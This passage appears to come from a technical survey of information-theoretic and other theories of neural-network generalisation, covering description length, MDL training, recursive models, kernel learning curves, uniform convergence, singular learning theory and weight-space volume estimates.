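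$$\min_{\text{weights computing } f}\ \frac{\sum_i |w_i|^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. With $p=2$, the left side is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises, measured in steps.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks:

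- Every non-zero weight is at least $\delta$ in size, so the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights, $N$. Stating where each one is takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, and its value takes a few more. A network with a small total therefore has a short program.
- To go the other way, Musat stores a program as a pattern of zeros and $\delta$s in a large, mostly empty matrix. The position of each non-zero entry carries about $\log_2 K(f)$ bits. A comparatively small number of other weights read the pattern and run the program.

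By this formula, a million-bit program needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size. The construction in the proof uses about 375,000 for the matrix alone, because the ratio approaches 1 very slowly. At a trillion bits, the construction still uses more than twice as many weights as the formula gives. The choice of universal computer doesn't affect the theorem, because it changes the description length by at most a constant number of bits, which vanishes from the ratio in the limit. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to choose between two models whose descriptions differ by 10,000 bits.

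Musat also derives a generalisation bound from the weight norm, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't yet give a numerical guarantee. The bound would also be loose for ordinary weights stored in small steps. For example, with $\delta=0.001$ and $p=2$, a single weight of 0.1 counts as 10,000 units.

The equivalence holds only for the smallest possible norm, and Musat doesn't analyse whether training comes close to it. No program can find that minimum for every function, because one that did could estimate Kolmogorov complexity well enough to produce the contradiction in the Berry argument. Weight decay also has to balance the norm against errors on the data, and the penalty strength that the theory requires depends on the length of the best possible code, which nobody knows in advance.

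Random weights don't establish the missing connection between small norms and short programs. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. It remains an open question whether random networks in the first case favour short programs in some other way.

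### A short transformer that training did not find

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a team at Google designed the code instead. They call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest total length, for any dataset, is within a constant of what any other two-part code can achieve. No transformer of fixed size can have such a code, but the team proved that a family of growing transformers can approach it. In their construction, extra tokens at the start of the input hold a program, and the network's other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. The prior gives each such network a length equal to that of its program, with no further bits for the interpreter, because the interpreter is part of the code.

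Gradient descent can't easily use a prior of this kind, so they also built a variational code with a *Gaussian mixture* prior, a sum of several bell curves that encourages the weights to cluster around a few shared values. They proved that these codes can also be asymptotically optimal, and tested one on computing the parity of whole strings of zeros and ones. They trained the transformers on shorter strings than those in the final test. For comparison, they also wrote a correct program and compiled it into weights by hand.

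| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Variational code length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled network had a description over 3,000 times shorter and was the only one to work on longer strings. The objective therefore favoured the right network, but training from random weights didn't find it. In a simpler test with a two-layer network, the learned prior collapsed to a single broad peak, whereas the hand-made solution had several narrow ones. The team suggests this collapse as one possible reason training failed. The experiment covers only one task and a solution the researchers already knew, so it doesn't show that short solutions generalise as a rule.

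The theory gives some architectural advice. If the layers share weights, the network's description doesn't have to grow with the number of layers. Together with rounding the weights and choosing the number of program tokens to suit the task, this brings the limit on the description's length to within a logarithmic term of the program's length. If the program is stored in wider layers instead, the number of weights can grow with the square of the program's length. But this advice comes from judging transformers by how briefly they can express programs for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. The team acknowledges that imitating such a machine can be inefficient and wastes a transformer's capacity for parallel arithmetic.

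### Description length as a training objective

Minimising the description length during training tests more directly whether the principle can choose an architecture. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did this with small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next. The tasks were artificial languages, such as strings of a's followed by equally many b's, or correctly matched brackets. For each language they had a network that gives exactly the right probabilities.

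They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score best. It could change weights and add or remove neurons and connections. One version minimised the total bits for the network and the training strings. Two others replaced the bits for the network with an L1 penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, or an L2 penalty, on their squares. The last version had no penalty but limited the size of the network. The table shows the percentage by which the final networks' test loss exceeded the best possible value.

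| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | Size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One type of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two types of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Simple English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL did best in every language. It also determined the architecture, since the search could remove parts that added more bits to the network's description than they saved in describing the data. For the language with two types of bracket, the search replaced the correct 579-bit network with a 327-bit one.

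The initial population already contained the correct network, so the experiment tests whether an objective keeps a good solution, not whether the search can find one. MDL didn't always keep it either. For the language with two types of bracket, a shorter network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training strings but 252 fewer to encode the network itself, so a good approximation scored better than the exact rule. In the simple English task, the chosen network gave a correct next word a probability of zero. Abudy and colleagues' claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is too strong for these two cases. With enough training strings, the exact rule would score better, because the extra bits caused by mistakes increase with the number of strings and the saving on the network doesn't.

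The results also depend on the language Abudy and colleagues chose for describing networks. They write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is short because it equals 1/10, while 0.02234 is long because it equals 1,117/50,000. The usual binary format for weights cannot represent 0.1 exactly. They also allowed each task the special activation functions that its correct network used. For the task with two types of bracket, these included taking the remainder after division by three, and the networks could also use neurons that multiply their inputs. A language without these parts would have to build them from simpler ones, and the correct network might then take more bits to describe than it saves in describing the data.

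All four objectives had the same parts available, so the special functions can't by themselves explain why MDL beat the other penalties. The comparison therefore supports counting all the information in a network once someone has chosen a language with suitable parts, but it doesn't show how to choose that language.

Gradient descent can't minimise this description length, because the length of a fraction doesn't change smoothly with its value. Abudy and colleagues therefore tested only the other objectives with gradient descent. On three languages, they started training from correct weights, but it moved the weights away from those values and ended with test losses between 0.1% and 5% above the optimum. They used only one strength for the L1 and L2 penalties, so a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less. The Gaussian mixture code from the parity experiment doesn't have this smoothness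 problem, but training failed to find solutions that were short under this code.

### When the shorter rule is the wrong one

Work on recursive language models, which a team at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago published in September 2026, appears to give clearer guidance on architecture. In ordinary *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a language model writes all its intermediate steps into one growing text and can read all of it. A *recursive* model opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there, and returns only the answer. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), it would work out double(2) in a text that doesn't contain the rest of the expression.

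For new problems of the same kind as the training problems, description length gives little reason to prefer a recursive model to a chain-of-thought transformer. The transformer can provably locate the current subproblem in the full text and then apply the recursive model's rule, using a constant number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more weights. The sharper Occam bound therefore grows by at most about a constant factor. If all models in a class have codewords of equal length, making the class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to each codeword. This helps to explain why general architectures can compete with specialised ones, although doubling the description length would still double the bound.

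The shortest rule that fits the training data may be a *shortcut* that fails on problems unlike those in training. Suppose a learner sees every string of zeros and ones up to four characters long, and has to recognise those with a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, and listing them may take fewer bits than stating the general rule, but the list fails on 000111. Similarly, in a full chain of thought, a value elsewhere in the text may happen to match the answer throughout training, and copying it may be simpler than doing the calculation.

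The team proved a precise version of this. Suppose the shortest rule that fits the training data by reading only the current subproblem takes 1,000 bits, and a chain-of-thought model fits the same data with a 900-bit rule. Then the 900-bit rule must use the surrounding text. For at least one training subproblem, it gives the right answer within the full text but a different answer when the subproblem appears alone.

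They tested both designs on arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers, using six-layer transformers. The full texts of the training examples were at most 595 tokens long, and both designs were at least 99.6% accurate within that limit. The table gives their accuracy on longer texts, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
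|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

In six further tests, the team planted a shortcut that worked during training and then stopped working. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between 70% and 99% of its answers matched the shortcut. The recursive model's accuracy stayed at 86% or above. By design, the recursive model had no access to the planted shortcuts, so these tests mainly confirm what the chain-of-thought model had learned. The length test is better evidence for recursion because it had no planted shortcut.

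The advice to use recursion doesn't follow from minimising description length in a fixed language, because that principle selects the shortcut whenever the shortcut is shorter. To make it select the recursive rule, the researchers defined a second language, which describes only the rule for the current subproblem. In this language, locating the subproblem takes no bits, and rules that use any other text have infinite length. The second language is a valid code, so the Occam bound applies to it equally well. The researchers chose it because they knew that the answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem itself, and that knowledge did not come from counting bits.

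## How other theories of generalisation compare

Other theories explain generalisation with quantities not measured in bits, such as the spectrum of a kernel, the size of the weights or the shape of the loss around a solution. Three questions help compare them with information-theoretic accounts: can the quantity be computed for a real network, does the architecture enter the theory, and does the theory predict the error or only limit it? Compression bounds can be computed for real networks, but the architecture affects them only through the measured compressed length, and they limit the error without predicting it.

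### Learning curves from kernels

A *kernel* is a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs. Kernel regression gives each training example a coefficient. To predict the label of a new input, it multiplies the input's similarity to each training example by that example's coefficient, then adds up the results. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that training a sufficiently wide network with suitable starting weights is almost exactly equivalent to kernel regression. The network's weights barely change during training, and its architecture determines the kernel.

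A kernel splits functions of the input into a list of independent patterns, each with a strength $\lambda_i$. Suppose the target contains pattern $i$ with coefficient $v_i$, the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner fits all $n$ training labels exactly. In 2020 Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived a formula for the average squared error on new data:

$$E=\frac{\sigma^2+\sum_i v_i^2(1-L_i)^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_i L_i^2},\qquad L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad \sum_i L_i=n.$$

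The number $L_i$ is the share of pattern $i$ that the learner has learned, and $\kappa$ takes whatever value makes the shares add up to $n$. Each example therefore raises the total by one, and most of the total goes to the strongest patterns. If the strengths fall as $i^{-a}$ and the squared coefficients as $i^{-b}$, the error without noise falls as $n^{-(b-1)}$, provided $b-1$ is less than $2a$. With $b=2$, doubling the data halves the error. The formula predicts the error itself, which no compression bound does. Its derivation uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but the formula agrees closely with experiments on kernel regression.

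The architecture affects generalisation through the strengths its kernel gives to different functions. Suppose each input is a row of 1,000 coin flips, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two neighbouring flips. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all positions alike, so it gives equal strength to all 499,500 products of two flips. The learner needs about half a million examples to learn any one of them, and with 50,000 examples the share of each product is at most about 10%. A convolutional kernel that compares patches of nine neighbouring flips, with the row closed into a ring, gives strength only to the 8,000 products whose two flips are at most eight places apart, so about 8,000 examples are enough.

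The kernel formula's estimate of half a million examples is far too high for a network that learns features, because a network whose first layer can change may learn which two flips matter and ignore the rest. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2023 that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn the product of two flips from a number of examples roughly proportional to the total number of flips. Specifying the pair takes 19 bits, so the Occam bound for a model with no training errors gives about 1,800 examples for 1% error at 99% confidence. This bound holds for any learner that finds the rule, but it doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find it.

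Qi also notes that the wide-network theory does not describe training well at practical widths. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is not a limit on kernels in general, because a learner can also adapt the kernel to the data. That is true, but applying the learning-curve formula then requires knowing the kernel that training produces, which the architecture alone does not determine.

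### Benign overfitting and long descriptions

The random lookup table in an earlier section had a small generalisation gap without a short description, but it predicted nothing. Linear regression gives an example that also predicts well. When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the training labels exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that this solution can predict well even when the labels are noisy. The inputs must vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in very many others, which absorb the noise.

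For example, take 1,000 training examples whose inputs have 10 strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak directions of variance 0.00001. The label is a signal of variance 1 from the strong directions plus noise of variance 0.01. Up to a constant factor, the fitted noise adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{10}{1{,}000}+\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\Big)$$

to the test error, which is about 1% of the noise variance. The weak directions also shrink the fitted signal by about 1%, which adds another 0.0001. The training error is zero and the test error is about 0.0102, barely above the unavoidable 0.01.

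The weights nevertheless need a long description. The inputs don't predict the noise, so weights that reproduce the labels must record it. Recording the noise to the nearest 0.001 takes about 8.7 bits per label, or 8,700 bits in total. At that length, the Occam gap term for a loss between 0 and 1 is 1.74, which is vacuous, while the actual gap is about 0.01.

In the example, the gap between training and test error is still about equal to the noise variance, because the model fits noise in training that it can't predict in testing. The overfitting is called "benign" because the test error stays close to the lowest possible value. Description length is still relevant, because a model that keeps only the 10 strong directions has a short description and makes nearly the same predictions on new data.

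### Norms, margins and stability

Norm-based accounts measure the size of the weights, or their distance from their starting values, and predict that networks with smaller norms have smaller generalisation gaps. These norms are easy to compute, and they reflect the architecture through how the norms of different layers are combined. But they depend on details of training that hardly affect the network's predictions. When Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, switching optimisers at the same learning rate changed the path norm by about six orders of magnitude for small training sets.

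Margin-based accounts measure how far the training examples lie from the decision boundary, relative to the size of the weights. The *margin* is the difference between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. Zhang and Louis divided the path norm by the margin, but with one optimiser the ratio still kept rising after the network had fitted every training label, while the test error stayed on a similar scale.

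Most of these accounts rely on *uniform convergence*, the guarantee that training error is close to true error for a whole set of models at once. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that this approach can fail even if the set contains only the models that the algorithm actually returns. A simplified version of their linear example goes as follows:

1. Each of $n$ examples has one signal input, equal to the label (+1 or −1) divided by $\sqrt n$, and $100n$ noise inputs. The noise inputs are Gaussian, with squares that add up to about 2.
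2. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results. This amounts to one step of gradient descent from zero.
3. On a new example, the signal contributes 1 to the score of the correct label and the noise contributes about ±0.2. The chance of a mistake is below one in a million.
4. On a training example, the learner has also stored that example's own noise, which contributes another 2.
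5. If someone reverses the sign of the noise in every training example, the stored noise contributes −2 and the total is about −1. The classifier now gets every example wrong.

The reversed training set is exactly as likely to come up as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for all likely classifiers on nearly all likely training sets, so it has to cover the trained classifier on the reversed set, where the true error is near zero and the error on the sample is 100%. The bound on the gap between the two errors is therefore close to 100 percentage points, although the actual gap on the original set is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres. They also found that published norm bounds for image networks grew as the training set grew, while the test error fell.

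The argument also limits compression bounds, because the Occam bound is a form of uniform convergence with a different margin for each model. Hoeffding's inequality holds in both directions, so the Occam margin must also cover the reversed training set. The gap term must then be at least about 1, which requires a description of about $2n/\ln2$ bits, or 2.9 bits per example, under any code fixed in advance. A bound computed from the classifier's original weights is therefore useless. As in the regression example, compressing the classifier avoids the problem, because keeping only the signal weight gives a very short description and no errors.

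Stability is the most that swapping one training example can change the loss. It also limits the generalisation gap, and researchers can bound it for some training procedures. Its usual form covers every possible training set, so it doesn't distinguish true labels from random ones, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2016. Their Inception network had a gap of 90 points on random labels, so a stability limit for the same training procedure must be at least about 90 points. That is too loose to be useful for the 14-point gap on true labels. Weaker forms that depend on the data avoid this problem but are much harder to bound.

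*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap without reference to the model. The bound depends on the *Rényi entropy* of the data source, a measure of how evenly its probability is spread, and holds for any algorithm that ignores the order of the training examples. The number of examples it requires grows exponentially with this entropy, and the paper proves that learning can require that many. If the source has $N$ equally likely outcomes, the number is of order $N$, so even 100 random bits of detail in each picture would require about $2^{100}$ pictures. The theorem explains why randomising labels makes learning harder, since it raises the entropy. But networks generalise from 50,000 pictures that almost never repeat, and a theory that ignores the architecture can't explain why some networks generalise so much better than others.

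### Singular learning theory

The classical formula for the extra description length of a model with $d$ parameters, $\tfrac d2\log n$, assumes that different parameter values always give different predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces $\tfrac d2$ with a *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ that accounts for this redundancy.

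The coefficient comes from volumes. Let $K(w)$ be the expected extra loss of weights $w$ compared with the best weights. For smooth enough models, the volume of the region where $K(w)\le\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1},$$

where $m$ is a whole number called the *multiplicity*. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a two-part code. They divide the model's predictions into groups that differ by a loss of at most about $1/n$, and give each group a probability equal to its share of the weight volume. A group's code length is the logarithm of one over that share. With finer groups, the code would make distinctions that $n$ examples can't justify. They prove that the whole code exceeds the shortest possible expected length for the data by

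$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$$

plus a bounded term. The proof assumes independent examples and a model class that contains the true source.

The simplest case has two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and an extra loss of $a^2b^2$. This is the loss of a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ when the correct output is always zero. If either weight is zero, the other has no effect. The extra loss is at most $\varepsilon$ wherever $|ab|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$, and integrating over the square shows that this region fills a share

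$$\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

of it. So $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. For an ordinary model with extra loss $a^2+b^2$, the region is a disc that fills a share $\pi\varepsilon/4$, so $\lambda=1$, which is $\tfrac d2$. The table gives the bits needed to specify the weights well enough when $\varepsilon=1/n$.

| Examples | Loss $a^2+b^2$ | Loss $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
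| 10,000 | 13.6 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20.3 bits | 7.0 bits |
| 100,000,000 | 26.9 bits | 9.9 bits |

Both models have two weights, but the redundant one needs about a third as many bits because its good weights form a cross, which has a much larger neighbourhood than a single point.

The theory also predicts the error of a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of all weights in proportion to their probability given the data. When $n$ is large, the learner's expected extra loss on new examples is approximately $\lambda/n$ nats. The theory also predicts when the learner will change solutions. The learner gives the most weight to the solution with the lowest total score, which is about $n$ times its loss plus $\lambda\ln n$. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats higher than another, but a learning coefficient $\lambda$ that is 100 lower. The learner gives more weight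 to this simpler solution up to about 117,000 examples, and to the more accurate one after that. Researchers have observed similar trade-offs in networks trained by gradient descent, but the theory doesn't yet explain them in that setting.

### Compressibility in Pythia models

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient of a large network exactly, so researchers estimate a version for one trained network, called the *local learning coefficient*. They move the weights randomly near their trained values, with a bias towards low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, one estimate took Urdshals and colleagues about three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

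They compared this coefficient with compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and saved copies from throughout training. For each saved copy, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. By a rough volume argument, keeping the extra loss below $\varepsilon$ should take about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per weight, so networks with larger coefficients should need more levels.

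Over long stretches of training, the number of levels rose in a nearly straight line with the estimated coefficient, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fits leave out some saved copies and any two measures that grow during training would be correlated. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gave a similar curve. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rather than for the levels themselves. Other compression methods agreed less well. Under factorisation, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship flattened out late in training for the largest model.

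The absolute values don't match either. The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds, so with $\varepsilon=0.5$ the formula gives a few hundred bits for a whole network. The coarsest possible grid in this experiment, with three levels, takes about 22 million bits for the smallest model. The formula omits constants and applies only to small $\varepsilon$, but Urdshals and colleagues call such coefficients unrealistic for large networks. The estimates may still be useful for comparing stages of one model's training.

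### The volume around a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the volume of the region around a trained network where the average divergence from its predictions stays below 0.01 nats. This volume is the probability that random starting weights land in the region. By the bits-back argument, the negative logarithm of this probability is a description length.

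One method estimates the volume of weight space in which a network's predictions stay nearly the same. It picks random directions and measures how far the weights can move in each before the predictions change too much. Nearly all of the volume lies along a few rare directions that allow very long moves, so ordinary sampling misses them and the estimate is far too low. Sampling flatter directions more often, using information the optimiser has already collected, partly corrects this.

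They also trained "poisoned" networks on CIFAR-10, adding a loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. These networks still fitted the training data but generalised worse. At the end of training, the estimated volume around a poisoned network was smaller than around a normal one, as a description-length account predicts. It had been larger for much of training and became smaller at about the time the validation loss and the loss on the separate set moved far apart.

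For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, longer than the roughly one billion bits needed to store every weight at 32-bit precision. The method tends to underestimate the volume, so the true description may be much shorter, but this estimate would not give a useful bound.

The volume also shrank with the permitted divergence as it would in an ordinary model, with an exponent of about $\tfrac d2$. Results for the local learning coefficient lie well below that value. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because they used the starting distribution, which limits the volume of flat directions. Either way, they detected the poisoned network without detecting the redundancy that singular learning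 theory relies on.

Geometry therefore explains part of what description length leaves open. The more weight volume an architecture devotes to a function, the shorter that function's code, whatever the function. But this doesn't explain why training should find functions with large volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample weights exactly as a Bayesian learner would. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate regions of low loss roughly in proportion to their volume, and call their results broadly consistent with such a *volume hypothesis*. The evidence so far doesn't confirm any specific version of it.

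### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson argues that the Occam bound, which he calls the countable-hypothesis bound, and PAC-Bayes bounds already cover three supposed mysteries: that networks with more weights than examples generalise, that they can fit noise and still predict well, and that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as models grow (*double descent*).

The central idea is a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out any others. Wilson's example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The model fits a line if the data lie on one, but uses the higher terms to fit pure noise exactly. In his tests, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a quadratic and an ordinary degree-15 polynomial on every dataset and at every size. Bounds based on the capacity of a class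 penalise such a model for what it could fit, whereas the Occam bound penalises only the description of the solution found, so a larger class doesn't by itself weaken the bound.

Linear regression also shows double descent. Suppose there are $n=100$ examples and $d$ independent features with equal variance. Noise in the labels adds $\sigma^2d/(n-d-1)$ to the test error when there are fewer features than examples, and $\sigma^2n/(d-n-1)$ when there are more. The extra error is about $\sigma^2$ with 50 features, $98\sigma^2$ with 98, $\sigma^2$ again with 200 and $0.11\sigma^2$ with 1,000. Near the peak, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and its weights have to be very large. With more features, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the effect of the noise over many features. Wilson reports that, in both a linear model and a ResNet-18, the number of directions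 in which the loss has high curvature rises until the model fits its training data, then falls along with the test error.

Researchers disagree about the role of the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that double descent is believed to result from the training algorithm's preference for certain solutions. Wilson thinks the optimiser isn't essential, because gradient descent on the full dataset generalises nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent. Even drawing random weights until some fit the training data can give competitive results, but Scherlis and Belrose note that the tests of this method covered only very simple tasks.

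Wilson is right that these effects are not unique to neural networks and don't contradict older theorems, but it is less clear that the theorems explain them. Suppose 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels are replaced with random ones, and a network fits them all yet predicts the true label of every new picture. Its error on new labels with the same noise is 18%. Reproducing the training labels takes at least 1.25 bits each on average, or about 62,500 bits in total, so the Occam bound can at best guarantee an error of no more than about 66%. With half the labels random, the lowest possible error is 45% and the bound is vacuous. The bound correctly worsens as noise increases, but it doesn't solve the original puzzle of why the memorised noise does so little damage.

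A second difficulty is that the tighter bounds often don't apply to the usual network. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 error as surprisingly tight, but Lotfi and colleagues obtained it with a prior chosen using part of the training data, and they argue that such bounds explain little. Zhang and Louis found that the compressed networks behind the other subspace bounds no longer fit their training data. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for language models don't need such severe compression.

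The most important gap is that the bounds do not explain why larger networks tend to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. They assume this bias and derive a guarantee from it. Wilson reports the tendency but calls the reason for it an open question. His argument also leaves out representation learning, which he regards as much of what sets neural networks apart, although other models can do it too. The kernel formula fails when networks learn representations.

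### The three tests compared

| Theory | Can researchers compute it? | Does the architecture enter? | Does it predict the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel learning curves | Yes, for a fixed kernel, with estimates of the target | Yes, through the kernel | Yes, until the network learns features |
| Norms and margins | Yes, easily | Yes, through how layers combine | No, and the limits can grow as the error falls |
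| Stability | Only as a bound, for some procedures | Only through the training procedure | No, and the usual limit is the same for random labels |
| Entropy of the data | Hard to estimate for images or text | No | No, only a limit |
| Singular learning theory | Only rough estimates for large networks | Yes, through redundancy in the weights | Yes, for Bayesian learners with enough data |
| Volume around a network | Yes, but with a large underestimate | Yes, through the volume given to each function | No, though it can rank some networks |
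| Compression bounds | Yes, as an upper limit on length | Only through the measured length | No, only a limit |
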